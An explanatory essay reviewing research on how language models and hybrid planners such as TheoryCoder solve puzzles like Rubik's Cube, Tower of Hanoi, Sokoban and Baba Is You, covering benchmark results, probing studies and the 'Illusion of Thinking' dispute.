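In *CubeBench*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the fault by giving agents a tool that plans for them. The agents had to solve Rubik's Cubes, with easy cubes one to four turns from solved and hard ones eight to twenty. When the cube was given as a string of 54 letters, GPT-5 solved 75% of the easy cubes, and most other models solved 20% or fewer. No model solved any hard cube.

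Gao and colleagues then added a program that finds the shortest solution. One version required the agent to translate the cube into the program's notation, while the other did the translation as well.

| Model | Hard cubes, no solver | With solver, agent translates | With solver that translates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 85% | 100% |

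They conclude that the agents mainly fail at tracking the cube's state over many imagined turns. The result fits at least as well with another explanation, that the agents searched poorly. Even without the solver, they could write code that turned the actual cube and reported the result, so they did not have to imagine the turns. GPT-5 did this using standard search methods, making an average of about 438,000 turns per hard cube. But with twelve turns available at each step, there are about 21,000 sequences of four turns and 430 million of eight, and GPT-5 failed to rule out enough of them. When the solver supplied a much better search, the distance to the solution no longer mattered.

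The solver did not help when an agent could not read the cube. Every model scored zero, even with the better solver, when the agents saw only pictures taken from a corner, which showed three faces at a time. GPT-5-mini had a similar problem in SokoBench when it gave a planner corridors of the wrong length.

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked for a representation of the board inside a language model. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to write plans for Blocksworld with three to five blocks and for a simple delivery puzzle. The model solved 97% to 100% of new problems of the same size without writing out the board between moves.

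They then used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted almost perfectly whether the next action was legal and whether the robot's arm was empty, but they were much worse at predicting which block lay on which. The model wrote nearly perfect plans even though the probes could recover only part of the board. The rest may have been encoded in a form that a linear probe can't read. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and Emami and colleagues did not test whether the model uses it.

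The training examples made a large difference. Some versions of the model learned from a classical planner's plans, and others from random sequences of legal moves. Emami and colleagues checked how often a model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. In Blocksworld, this happened in 80% of tests after training on random moves and in 9% after training on the planner's plans. Good plans include few of the legal moves available, so a model that learns only from them gets little practice at recognising the rest. Yet the probes found information about legality inside both kinds of model.

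The model could learn the rules without learning to plan. On problems with six to ten blocks, more than half of the plans from the version trained on random moves contained only legal moves, but none reached the goal. The version trained on the planner's plans solved 59% of the problems with six blocks and 6% of those with ten. The random sequences were only two to five moves long, which may partly explain why the first version failed. It is hard to say how much of this applies to o1 or GPT-5, which are far larger and can describe the board in their long written reasoning.

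### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Sometimes a model seems to have the right plan and fails anyway. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) set off a public argument about such failures. The Apple researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. The models could not use code.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which varied between models. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255 moves. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until roughly the point where they started to fail. After that they wrote less, though they were well below their output limit. On the largest puzzles, Claude often settled on a wrong answer early and did not recover.

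Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution procedure in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This is the best evidence that the failure is in execution, because a model that has the procedure has little left to plan. Sinha and colleagues add that the models must have known the plan, because they started correctly and kept going for many moves. Shojaee and colleagues got the same result with a less familiar puzzle, in which two rows of checkers swap places. That weakens the objection that the hint was useless because the models already knew the more famous puzzle by heart.

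Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the models had reached their output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks at most. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. Lawsen concedes that the limit cannot explain failures at eight disks. He suggests that models cut their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

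Models do sometimes abbreviate long answers, but an abbreviated answer should be incomplete, and many of these answers were wrong. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then asking again from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, and they often shuffled disks back and forth without breaking a rule. This looks more like the lack of a plan than a mistake in carrying one out.

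The critics had a stronger case on River Crossing. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, six or more pairs can never get across, and Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' attempts at those puzzles as failures. They have since removed those puzzles, and point out that most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

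Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, in as many as 200 crossings. It had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger boat allows many solutions and a routine the player can repeat, while the smaller one allows very few safe sequences.

The last complaint was that the models had no tools. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. Writing this program is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered it. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave o4-mini the River Crossing puzzle with five pairs and a boat that holds three. Without code, it failed and sometimes declared solvable puzzles like this one impossible.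 With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved it, usually by writing a breadth-first search.

Khan and colleagues then tried 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and returned an invalid answer, while o4-mini simulated its first plan, found the fault and switched to one that worked. This is a single demonstration on a puzzle that Gemini solved at five times the size, but it shows that a simulator can let a model find a mistake before making a move.

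Shojaee and colleagues answer that allowing tools would defeat the purpose of the test, as a calculator would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. They are right if the test is meant to measure what a model can work out unaided, because a model that writes and runs a breadth-first search is acting as a hybrid planner.

Khan and colleagues also propose that the failures come from small error rates compounding over many moves. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right would complete a 13-disk puzzle, which takes 8,191 moves, only 44% of the time. But a constant error rate per move doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve, since the first mistake would tend to come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. The failures also don't come from the randomness with which language models normally choose each token.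 DeepSeek R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles with random choice, but none when it always chose the most probable next token.

In the Tower of Hanoi, then, models most likely fail because they make mistakes in execution, at a rate that depends on the size of the puzzle. A simple rule gives every move, so there is almost nothing else to get wrong. But in River Crossing with the small boat, models failed within a dozen crossings, which is too few for slips to add up. The difficulty there was finding a safe order.

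### What a simulator, a search or better training can fix

An outside simulator can update the board for the agent. It returns the state after each move, catches illegal moves, and lets the agent test a plan before committing to it. That removes most of the errors that Qwen3-4B made with seven disks. However, the simulator needs the right starting board and correct rules. The agent also still has to choose the moves, and GPT-5 solved none of the hard Rubik's Cube puzzles even with a perfect simulator.

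Search prevents short-sighted choices within the depth it can reach. In a correct simulator, a complete search also returns a plan that ordinary software can carry out, so execution errors no longer accumulate. But the number of possible move sequences grows exponentially with their length. Breadth-first search was enough for the river-crossing puzzle with five pairs, but it would be hopeless for a Rubik's Cube twenty turns from solved without a good way to rule out most sequences. A planner for long games therefore needs shortcuts, such as abstract actions that each cover many moves.

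Training can reduce all of these faults without outside help, but no experiment here shows that it removes them completely. Reasoning training stopped errors from spreading between turns in the Qwen3 models and helped an ALFWorld agent match FLARE. Memory is useful in fewer cases, because storing the board or plan helps only an agent that would otherwise forget it.

Some researchers suggest that the limit is built into the models. Monti and colleagues see signs of this in SokoBench, and Shojaee and colleagues write of "an inherent compute scaling limit". The models' architecture does impose a constraint. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can't carry out an unlimited chain of steps that each depend on the last before it writes the first word of its answer. Sinha and colleagues found that even very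 large models could not add more than about six numbers when they had to answer immediately.

Written reasoning avoids that constraint by spreading the work over many tokens. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, which is the same underlying network with further training in reasoning, got past 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps on the same task and wrote a correct 1,729-step plan in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. These results are incompatible with a fixed limit at 25 or 100 moves. Sinha and colleagues say their findings describe current models and might change with further training. Architecture can still affect how far a model gets. In their tests, Qwen3-Next, which uses a modified form of attention, outperformed larger models with standard attention.

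A language model can also fit only a limited number of tokens in one answer. At ten tokens a move, the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi would take more than ten million tokens, and the million-step system succeeded by dividing the work among separate calls. A higher token limit would not be enough for the hardest Sokoban levels, but classical planners fail on those too, so a language model's failure on one of them is not evidence of a flaw specific to transformers.

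## How does a hybrid planner learn a game and plan in it?

TheoryCoder, the hybrid planner that Ahmed and colleagues tested against o1, relies on people to write a few abstract actions, or operators, for each game, such as "push this box into a hole". A classical planner puts the operators in order, so the breadth-first search in GPT-4o's simulator only has to find the individual moves that carry out each one.

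### Where the design comes from

TheoryCoder comes from theory-based reinforcement learning, a line of research into how people learn a new video game in a few minutes. The idea is that they form a small theory of the game, for example that spiders kill and keys open doors, then test it and use it. An agent of this kind stores its theory as a program, plans by running the program, and explores by looking for events the program can't yet predict.

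*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* describes the first such agent, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent). Two of its creators, Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum, later worked on TheoryCoder. EMPA wrote its theories in part of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a small language for Atari-style games. A theory lists the kinds of object in the game, how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories.

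EMPA chose among them by Bayesian inference. If θ is a theory, s the states the agent has observed and a the actions it has taken, then

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ).

The last term is the probability of the theory before any observations. EMPA treated all theories as equally likely at the start, so their ranking depended on how well each one explained what had happened. EMPA also assumed that two kinds of object always affect each other in the same way, so it could learn most of how a pair interacts from a single collision. To explore, it planned routes that would bring together kinds of object it had never seen touch.

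Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured learning efficiency, which is higher when a player wins more levels in fewer steps. EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 games. Double DQN, a standard agent that learns by adjusting a neural network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of them. On Sokoban, one of its worst games, EMPA won a level in fewer than three of its ten runs. EMPA was also slow, and the researchers allowed it up to 24 hours for each game.

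Baba Is You was beyond EMPA for a different reason. In EMPA's theories, objects can move on their own, but everything else happens only when two objects touch. In Baba Is You, lining up the words "rock is flag" turns every rock on the board into a flag, including rocks that nothing has touched.

TheoryCoder's Python programs can express such a rule in a few lines, but they also make the set of possible theories much larger. A language model reads the observations and proposes a program to fit them, so TheoryCoder doesn't score the theories one by one. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model as a fast, approximate replacement for EMPA's inference.

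### What people write and what GPT-4o writes

In the 2025 version of TheoryCoder, the Python simulator is the only part that the system learns.

| Part | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL domain file | A person, for each game | The operators and predicates |
| PDDL problem file | A person, for each level | The starting situation and the goal, expressed in predicates |
| Predicate tests, in Python | A person, for each game | Code that checks whether a predicate is true of a given board |
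| Description of the game | A person, for each game | Ordinary text for GPT-4o's prompt |
| Transition function, in Python | GPT-4o | The predicted next state for any state and action |

The agent also needs the board as data, with the coordinates of every object. It can't play from a picture.

A predicate is a true-or-false statement about the board, such as "this box is not yet in a hole". An operator has preconditions, which are the predicates that must be true before it can start, and effects, which are the predicates that are true or no longer true when it has finished. The operator describes only the situation to reach, and the search finds the moves that lead to it.

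The Sokoban file has one operator, `push_to_hole`, which applies to any box that is not yet in a hole. Its effects are that the box is now in a hole and that no box is stuck. Without the second effect, the search could accept moves that put one box in a hole but jam another in a corner.

In Push Boulders, the operator moves the player from one region of the maze to the next through the narrow gap between them. In BabyAI, the operators are dropping an object, clearing a doorway and putting one object next to another. In Baba Is You, the agent can move to an object, push one object to another, form a rule or break one.

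Ahmed and colleagues defend these hand-written parts by arguing that people don't start from nothing either. Someone new to a game already has the idea of opening a door or going to another room, and only has to learn how it works in that game. They add that these ideas alone aren't enough to win levels. A player can know that words form rules without knowing what "rock is flag" will do.

That is a fair defence of "move to" and "form a rule". It is less convincing for some of the other entries, which contain advice about how to play. The "no box is stuck" effect warns the agent about the main danger in Sokoban before it has made a move. In BabyAI, one effect of dropping an object is that the object is not near a door, which stops the agent from leaving a key in the doorway. In Push Boulders, the files record which regions of the maze connect, so a person has already done part of the work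 of finding a route. (The 2026 version has a language model write the operators and predicates too.)

### From operators to moves

TheoryCoder plays a new game in the following steps.

1. It takes up to ten random actions and records the state before and after each one.
2. GPT-4o receives these records, the starting state, the list of possible actions and the description of the game, and writes a first version of the transition function.
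3. Fast Downward, the classical planner, reads the two PDDL files and returns a sequence of operators.
4. For each operator in turn, a breadth-first search tries out moves in the simulator until it reaches a state where the operator's effects are true.
5. TheoryCoder makes those moves in the real game and keeps two records, one of the states it predicted and one of the states that followed.
6. If this doesn't win the level, TheoryCoder compares the two records. GPT-4o receives any differences and rewrites the function, and TheoryCoder plans again.
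7. If there are no differences, TheoryCoder carries out an exploratory plan, which is an experiment meant to produce one.

Ahmed, Irie and colleagues write that the simulator starts empty, with a function that predicts that no action changes anything. Every random action that does change something then produces a prediction error for GPT-4o to fix.

The two planners work on different versions of the same level. Fast Downward plans with only predicates and operators, so a walk across a large room is a single step. It uses heuristic search, estimating how far each situation is from the goal and using the estimates to choose which one to explore next (Helmert, 2011, *The Fast Downward Planning System*). The breadth-first search uses the full board, but its task is much smaller because it only has to find the moves that complete one operator.

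A function called the checker connects the two. Suppose the player is at square (4, 3), the flag is at (4, 4), and the current operator is "move to the flag", whose effect is that the player and the flag overlap. The search uses the simulator to predict the result of each of the four possible moves, and the checker runs the Python test for "overlap" on each prediction. The test succeeds only for up, so the search returns "up".

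T̂ is GPT-4o's estimate of the true transition function T. For each operator, the search looks for the shortest list of moves that leads, according to T̂, to a state where the operator's effects are true. The plan for the level is these lists joined end to end. The whole plan may not be the shortest possible, because the quickest way to push the first box into a hole might leave the player on the wrong side of the second box.

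### A worked example: "rock is flag"

In the fifth Baba Is You level that Ahmed and colleagues used, the rule "flag is win" is in force but there is no flag on the board. The player, Baba, has to form the rule "rock is flag" and walk onto what used to be a rock. TheoryCoder had already won four levels with a simulator that could push words and form and break rules, but the simulator had no code for a rule that turns one object into another.

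The plan has two operators: form "rock is flag", then move Baba to the flag. For the first, the search finds the pushes that line up the three words, and TheoryCoder makes those moves in the real game. The simulator predicts that square (9, 3) will still hold a rock, but in the game it now holds a flag. Without a repair, the search could not plan the second operator, because the simulated board has no flag for Baba to reach.

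GPT-4o then receives a prompt with the name of the operator, the states before and after it, and a list of the errors. The list shows that the rock is gone, that a flag has the same coordinates, and that Baba can now step onto flags. GPT-4o responds with new code. In simplified form, the repair is:

```python
if "rock is flag" in state["rules"]:
    state["flags"] += state["rocks"]
    state["rocks"] = []
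    state["can_step_on"].append("flag")
```

The second and third lines turn the rocks into flags. The last line lets Baba step onto a flag. Without it, the search would have no way to finish the level. With this code, forming the rule in the simulator produces a flag at (9, 3), and the search finds the path to it. The repair took one call to GPT-4o.

The prompt includes the operator's name to show GPT-4o which part of the game to look at. Ahmed and colleagues found that without this name, GPT-4o could miss some of the errors, and fixing them took another call.

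The repair is narrower than the game's real rule. In Baba Is You, any rule of the form "X is Y", where both are objects, turns every X into a Y. The code that Ahmed and colleagues print covers only rocks and flags, so if a later level depended on "wall is flag", the simulator would be wrong again and need another repair. TheoryCoder looks for errors only after a plan has failed, so mistakes in the simulator can remain as long as its plans keep winning.

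The operator for forming "rock is flag" has only one effect, which is to put the rule in force. It doesn't link the rule to the appearance of a flag, a link the agent has yet to learn. Fast Downward, as a classical planner, looks for actions that help to reach its goal, so the hand-written files must make the rule useful for reaching the goal, for example by including the rule in it. In that case, the person who wrote the files has supplied the main idea of the puzzle, and the agent has to learn what the rule does and find the moves.

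TheoryCoder could also find the rule by experiment. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the example once with the rule as part of the main plan and once as an exploratory plan.

### Experiments when no prediction was wrong

Comparing predictions with results reveals a mistake in the simulator only if the agent has taken an action that the simulator predicts wrongly. In the eleventh Baba Is You level, a substance called goop blocks the way to the flag. Pushing a rock into the goop destroys both and clears a path. If the simulator lacks that rule, the search finds no route to the flag and fails before the agent has made a move that could reveal the mistake.

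TheoryCoder then lists possible experiments by filling in every operator with every combination of objects, such as pushing a rock to the flag or to the goop. It keeps those whose preconditions are true at the start of the level. Forming "flag is win" is not on the list, for example, because that rule is already in force. As with an ordinary plan, TheoryCoder searches for the moves to carry out each experiment and records the predicted and actual results.

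Pushing the rock into the goop produced the missing evidence. The simulator predicted that the rock and the goop would both be at square (8, 4), and in the game both disappeared. Even with this result, GPT-4o needed four calls to get the code right:

- The first version removed the rock but left the goop.
- The second removed the goop, but only when Baba stepped on it.
- The third made an irrelevant change, which allowed objects to overlap with the flag.
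- The fourth removed the rock and the goop together.

GPT-4o failed three times to write the correct rule, even though the experiment had isolated the event and the rule is only one sentence long. This suggests that GPT-4o was an unreliable programmer here, and that TheoryCoder succeeded because it could test each version against the game.

TheoryCoder's method for choosing experiments is crude. With ten kinds of object, "push x to y" alone gives 90 combinations, and the agent cannot rank them by how much it would learn from each. EMPA was more selective because it ignored pairs of objects it had already seen touch. TheoryCoder's experiments also depend on the operators. If something happens only when the player stands still for two turns, and no operator involves standing still, the agent could discover it only by luck.

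An experiment can also ruin the level, for instance by using up the only rock, so learning this way is practical only if the agent can start again. Ahmed and colleagues allowed up to five retries after the first attempt at each level. A player with only one attempt would have to be more careful.

The agent can reuse its simulator on later levels because the simulator describes the game rather than a particular board. In Sokoban and Push Boulders, GPT-4o's first version of the simulator was correct, so TheoryCoder played all the remaining levels without calling the language model again. Its simulator for Baba Is You also worked in Baba Is AI, a simplified version of the game, where TheoryCoder won all 40 levels with no further learning.

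### Why two levels of planning save time

Even with a correct simulator, the planner still has to search for a solution. With four possible actions at each step, there are 4³⁰ sequences of 30 moves, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. If operators divide a 30-move solution into three stages of ten moves, the planner has to search at most 4¹⁰ sequences per stage. The total is then at most 3 × 4¹⁰, or about 3.1 million, which is smaller by a factor of about 370 billion.

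With b possible actions at each move, finding a solution of n moves requires searching about bⁿ sequences. Dividing the solution into stages of k moves reduces this to (n/k) × bᵏ. If k stays the same, a solution twice as long takes only twice as much work, because it has twice as many stages. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Knoblock, 1991) proves that planning in levels can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, under certain assumptions.

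These figures greatly exaggerate the saving for a player walking around an empty room, because most of the sequences lead to the same few squares. Moving left then up, for example, ends in the same place as moving up then left. A search that remembers the states it has visited can skip these repeats. On a square grid, a search that never steps straight back but doesn't otherwise check for repeats generates on the order of 3ʳ states within r moves of the start, while a breadth-first search that removes repeats generates on the order of r² (Korf, Zhang and colleagues, 2005, *Frontier Search*).

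On an open floor, a player can reach at most 2r² + 2r + 1 squares in r moves. That is 1,861 squares for 30 moves, and 663 in total for three stages of ten moves. Both numbers are far smaller than 3.1 million, and using stages now reduces the count by a factor of about three instead of 370 billion.

Crates make the problem much larger again, because a state includes the position of every crate as well as the player's. A warehouse with 50 open squares has 50 possible states when it holds only the player, and about 10.6 million when it also holds four identical crates. Skipping repeated states still helps, but a search for the complete solution may have to examine a large share of the 10.6 million. A search that can stop as soon as one crate is in a hole usually examines far fewer.

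The calculation assumes that finishing one stage never spoils a later one. In Sokoban it often can, so the operator requires that no box is stuck. But nothing in the operator as written leads Fast Downward to push one box before another, even when the order determines whether the level can be won.

### How much time it saved

To measure how much time the operators save, Ahmed and colleagues removed them and used breadth-first search to look for the whole solution at once. They gave the planner 500 seconds per level and averaged the times over five runs.

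| Level | With operators | Without operators | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban 1 | 24.58 s | over 500 s | more than 20 |
| Sokoban 2 | 0.40 s | 149.70 s | 374 |
| Sokoban 3 | 0.13 s | 2.61 s | 20 |
| Sokoban 4 | 0.24 s | 0.76 s | 3 |
| Sokoban 5 | 0.03 s | 0.07 s | 2 |
| Push Boulders 2 | 30.11 s | 432.58 s | 14 |
| Push Boulders 3 | 434.89 s | over 500 s | more than 1.1 |
| Push Boulders 4 | 8.14 s | 59.73 s | 7 |

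The first Push Boulders level is missing because it is simple enough not to need stages, so the two versions take the same time.

Planning was faster with operators on every level in the table, with the largest advantage on Sokoban 2. On Sokoban 4 and 5, the search without operators also finished in under a second, so the operators made no practical difference. Ahmed and colleagues didn't time BabyAI or Baba Is You in the same way, because the boards are small and the operators hardly changed the planning time.

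The planner needed the operators to finish in time on only two levels, Sokoban 1 and Push Boulders 3. With them, it still took more than seven minutes on Push Boulders 3, which was close to the limit. It could have run out of time on a maze with somewhat larger regions even with the operators, because dividing a level into stages doesn't help if a single stage is still too long for a breadth-first search.

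The comparison also uses a weak baseline, breadth-first search, which examines moves away from the goal as readily as moves towards it. EMPA's planner favoured states in which the relevant objects were closer together. A search with that kind of guidance would probably do better without operators than breadth-first search does in the table, and the guidance could also speed up the search within each stage. Ahmed and colleagues expect larger games to need a more sophisticated planner, and they suggest using the language model to guide the search.

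## How did o1 and a hybrid planner compare on the same levels?

Ahmed and colleagues tested o1 and TheoryCoder on 39 levels of four games. TheoryCoder won all 39 and o1 won 22, even though TheoryCoder relied on a weaker language model, GPT-4o, and used it only to write and repair the simulator. The gap was widest in Sokoban and Push Boulders, where o1 won one level in each. When the researchers gave o1 the true rules of Baba Is You and an outline of the winning plan, it won only one more level of that game.

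o1 received each board as text, along with a description of the game in ordinary English, and wrote out a complete list of moves. If the plan failed, it could try again up to five times, and each new prompt showed the states that its earlier plans had produced. After six failures, the level counted as lost. TheoryCoder got the same kind of description and the same limit of six model calls per level. Ahmed and colleagues chose o1 as the opponent because OpenAI had designed it for more difficult reasoning and planning than GPT-4o.

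### Levels won and lost

| Game | Levels | o1, first attempt | o1, up to six attempts | TheoryCoder | Model calls, o1 | Model calls, TheoryCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Push Boulders | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 19 | 1 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 49 | 2 |
| Baba Is You (KekeCompetition version) | 13 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 39 | 7 |
| Total | 39 | 16 | 22 | 39 | 132 | 11 |

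Retries helped o1 win six levels, five of them in BabyAI, always on the second or third attempt. None of its fourth, fifth or sixth attempts worked, a total of 51 plans across the 17 levels it lost. More retries of the same kind would probably have made little difference.

In both Sokoban and Push Boulders, o1 won only the easiest level, judging by how much searching TheoryCoder needed. Some of the levels it lost were also easy for a computer. It failed six times on the fourth Sokoban level, which a plain breadth-first search in the simulator solved in under a second. In BabyAI, o1 won nine of the first ten levels and three of the last seven.

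Ahmed and colleagues conclude that o1 struggles with long-horizon planning. That is plausible, but they don't give the number of moves in each solution. Their results therefore can't show how o1's success changed with solution length, which the Blocksworld tests did show for o1-preview.

### Mistakes in the order of moves

Ahmed and colleagues describe only a few of o1's mistakes. In Push Boulders, it had trouble with levels where the player must dissolve the poisons in a certain order. In BabyAI, it unlocked a door and then dropped the key in the doorway, which blocked the way to the next room. It also often made mistakes when placing one object next to another, though it could sometimes correct them on a later attempt.

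An agent that sees the board after every move could pick up a badly placed key again, but o1 had already written the rest of its moves, so this mistake could ruin its whole attempt. TheoryCoder's hand-written operator for dropping an object included a warning against the mistake, but o1's ordinary prompt did not. Part of the gap in BabyAI may come from that warning.

Ahmed and colleagues don't sort o1's failures by type, so the cause is unclear for most of the levels it lost. On 12 of those 17 levels, however, TheoryCoder won with the simulator it already had, without calling GPT-4o. Those 12 levels therefore required only rules that an agent could have learned from earlier levels.

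But o1 may not have had the same chance to learn. It got feedback from its own failed plans, and Ahmed and colleagues describe no way for it to carry lessons from one level to the next, whereas TheoryCoder kept its program. An o1 agent with a file of notes about the rules would have made a fairer comparison, and it would still have chosen every move itself.

### When o1 had the rules and the outline of a winning plan

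Ahmed and colleagues ran o1 again on the 13 Baba Is You levels to find out whether it had lost because it didn't know the rules. This time the prompt contained the true transition function and the high-level plan that would win the level. For the fifth level, such a plan is to form "rock is flag" and then move Baba to the flag. o1 still had to work out the individual moves.

With the help, o1 won nine of the 13 levels, compared with eight with the ordinary prompt. It won the fifth level, which it had lost before, on its third attempt, and needed two attempts instead of one on the sixth. The outcome and number of attempts were the same on the other 11 levels. The five levels it lost with the ordinary prompt are the most informative.

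| Baba Is You level | o1, ordinary prompt | o1, with rules and plan | Calls TheoryCoder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | lost | lost | 0 |
| 5 | lost | won on third attempt | 1 |
| 10 | lost | lost | 1 |
| 11 | lost | lost | 4 |
| 13 | lost | lost | 0 |

TheoryCoder had to repair its simulator on levels 5, 10 and 11. On level 5, the missing rule was that "rock is flag" turns rocks into flags. o1 won that level once its prompt included the rules and the plan, so lack of knowledge may well have been the problem there. On levels 10 and 11, o1 lost even when its prompt included the missing rules. TheoryCoder needed no new knowledge for levels 3 and 13.

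An outline still leaves many individual moves to work out. If Baba stands just to the left of a word tile that has to go two squares right and one up, the moves are right, right, down, right, up, because Baba has to walk around the tile to push it from below. Forming a rule can mean doing this for three tiles without pushing any of them against a wall, where they might get stuck.

The transition function in o1's prompt specifies the result of any single move. To plan with it, o1 has to apply it to one predicted board after another and keep every coordinate correct. TheoryCoder runs its function as a program, so the computer calculates each new board.

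Running the rules as code could be much more reliable than having a model apply them from text. With four moves to try from each position, a search through 1,000 positions applies the function 4,000 times. A model that applied it correctly 99.9% of the time would complete only about 2% of such searches without a mistake. However, a good player doesn't need to examine that many positions, and o1 won seven of these levels on its first attempt with the ordinary prompt.

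Knowing the rules and the main steps was not enough for o1 on the four levels it lost both times. This test doesn't show whether o1 chose bad moves or lost track of the board, since an agent must choose good moves and track the board to turn the outline into a solution. Shojaee and colleagues isolated execution more cleanly in the Tower of Hanoi by including in the prompt a procedure that determines every move, but that didn't help their models much either.

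Van Wetten found a similar weakness in GPT-4o, whose moves in Baba Is You often didn't match the solution it had just described. TheoryCoder won with GPT-4o by using a search to choose the moves, so its win probably doesn't mean that GPT-4o was the better player.

The control test is too small to support a stronger conclusion. The help turned one of five losses into a win, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 72%. Ahmed and colleagues also ran the test only in Baba Is You. The obvious games to repeat it in are Sokoban and Push Boulders, where o1 did worst and the boards are largest.

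### How much did the hand-written operators matter?

People wrote TheoryCoder's operators, and in doing so they may have solved the hard part of each level for it. The control test partly addresses this objection, because it gave o1 the high-level plan as well. The planning times are better evidence on this point for Sokoban and Push Boulders.

Without operators, TheoryCoder's breadth-first search still solved seven of the nine levels in these two games within the time limit. o1 won two of the nine, and the search solved five of the seven that o1 lost. GPT-4o's first simulators for both games were already correct, so the operators didn't help it learn the rules either.

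In these games, most of TheoryCoder's advantage therefore came from searching inside a correct simulator. The operators may have mattered more in BabyAI, where they steered the agent away from blocked doorways, and in Baba Is You, where they also guided its experiments.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that writing operators is tedious and that people could disagree about the right set. In their 2026 follow-up, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues call this reliance on hand-written abstractions TheoryCoder's main limitation. In their new version, TheoryCoder-2, GPT-4o writes the operators and the predicate tests, guided by short examples from unrelated toy problems.

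A later study compared TheoryCoder-2 with o4-mini, a reasoning model newer than o1, on 13 tasks. In the hardest BabyAI task, which combines picking up keys and unlocking doors, TheoryCoder-2 won two of three layouts and o4-mini won at most one. This suggests that a hybrid planner can keep an advantage without hand-written operators, although three layouts are very few. Every agent, including o4-mini alone, solved the study's single Sokoban level, so o1's poor score in the earlier study doesn't mean that reasoning models fail at Sokoban in general.

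### What the number of model calls measures

o1 made 132 model calls and TheoryCoder made 11, a ratio that makes the gap look larger than the number of wins does. o1 made 102 of its calls on the 17 levels it lost, at six per level, so its total mostly reflects losses that the win count already captures. It won the other 22 levels with 30 calls.

Counting calls also favours an agent that can reuse its work. TheoryCoder uses calls to produce a simulator on the first level of a game and then needs none for later levels, while o1 has to write a new plan every time. Each agent won the first Push Boulders level with one call, so TheoryCoder would have shown no saving if the game had ended there.

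Calls also differ greatly in how much computation they use. o1 may write thousands of words of private reasoning before it answers, while GPT-4o writes none. In the Blocksworld tests, o1-preview cost about 65 times as much per problem as GPT-4o, so TheoryCoder's saving in money may have been proportionally larger than its saving in calls. But counting calls leaves out TheoryCoder's search, which can take minutes of ordinary computing time.

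Ahmed and colleagues measure *sample efficiency* by the number of model calls. The term usually means how little experience an agent needs, which EMPA's developers measured in steps of play. TheoryCoder's random moves and exploratory plans use steps in the real game but don't always require a model call. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how many moves or restarts each agent needed, so it is unclear which one learned from less experience.

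The follow-up study uses a better measure, the number of tokens. TheoryCoder-2, which writes a model of the game, used 121,529 tokens over all 13 tasks, 23% fewer than o4-mini's 157,206. When Ahmed, Irie and colleagues made TheoryCoder-2 start afresh on each task, it used 268,241 tokens, 71% more than o4-mini.

Even when TheoryCoder-2 could reuse what it had learned, o4-mini used fewer tokens on easy games. Both agents won all three of the simplest tasks, but o4-mini used about 11,000 tokens in total, compared with 48,000 for TheoryCoder-2. On the hardest BabyAI layouts, TheoryCoder-2 used only about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens per layout because it had already learned to pick up keys and unlock doors, while o4-mini used between 30,000 and 50,000.

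### Moving the simulator to another game

The original TheoryCoder also won all 40 levels of Baba Is AI with the simulator it had learned in the KekeCompetition version of Baba Is You. The same code worked even though the two versions look different and the winning object in Baba Is AI may be a key, a ball or a flag in one of several colours.

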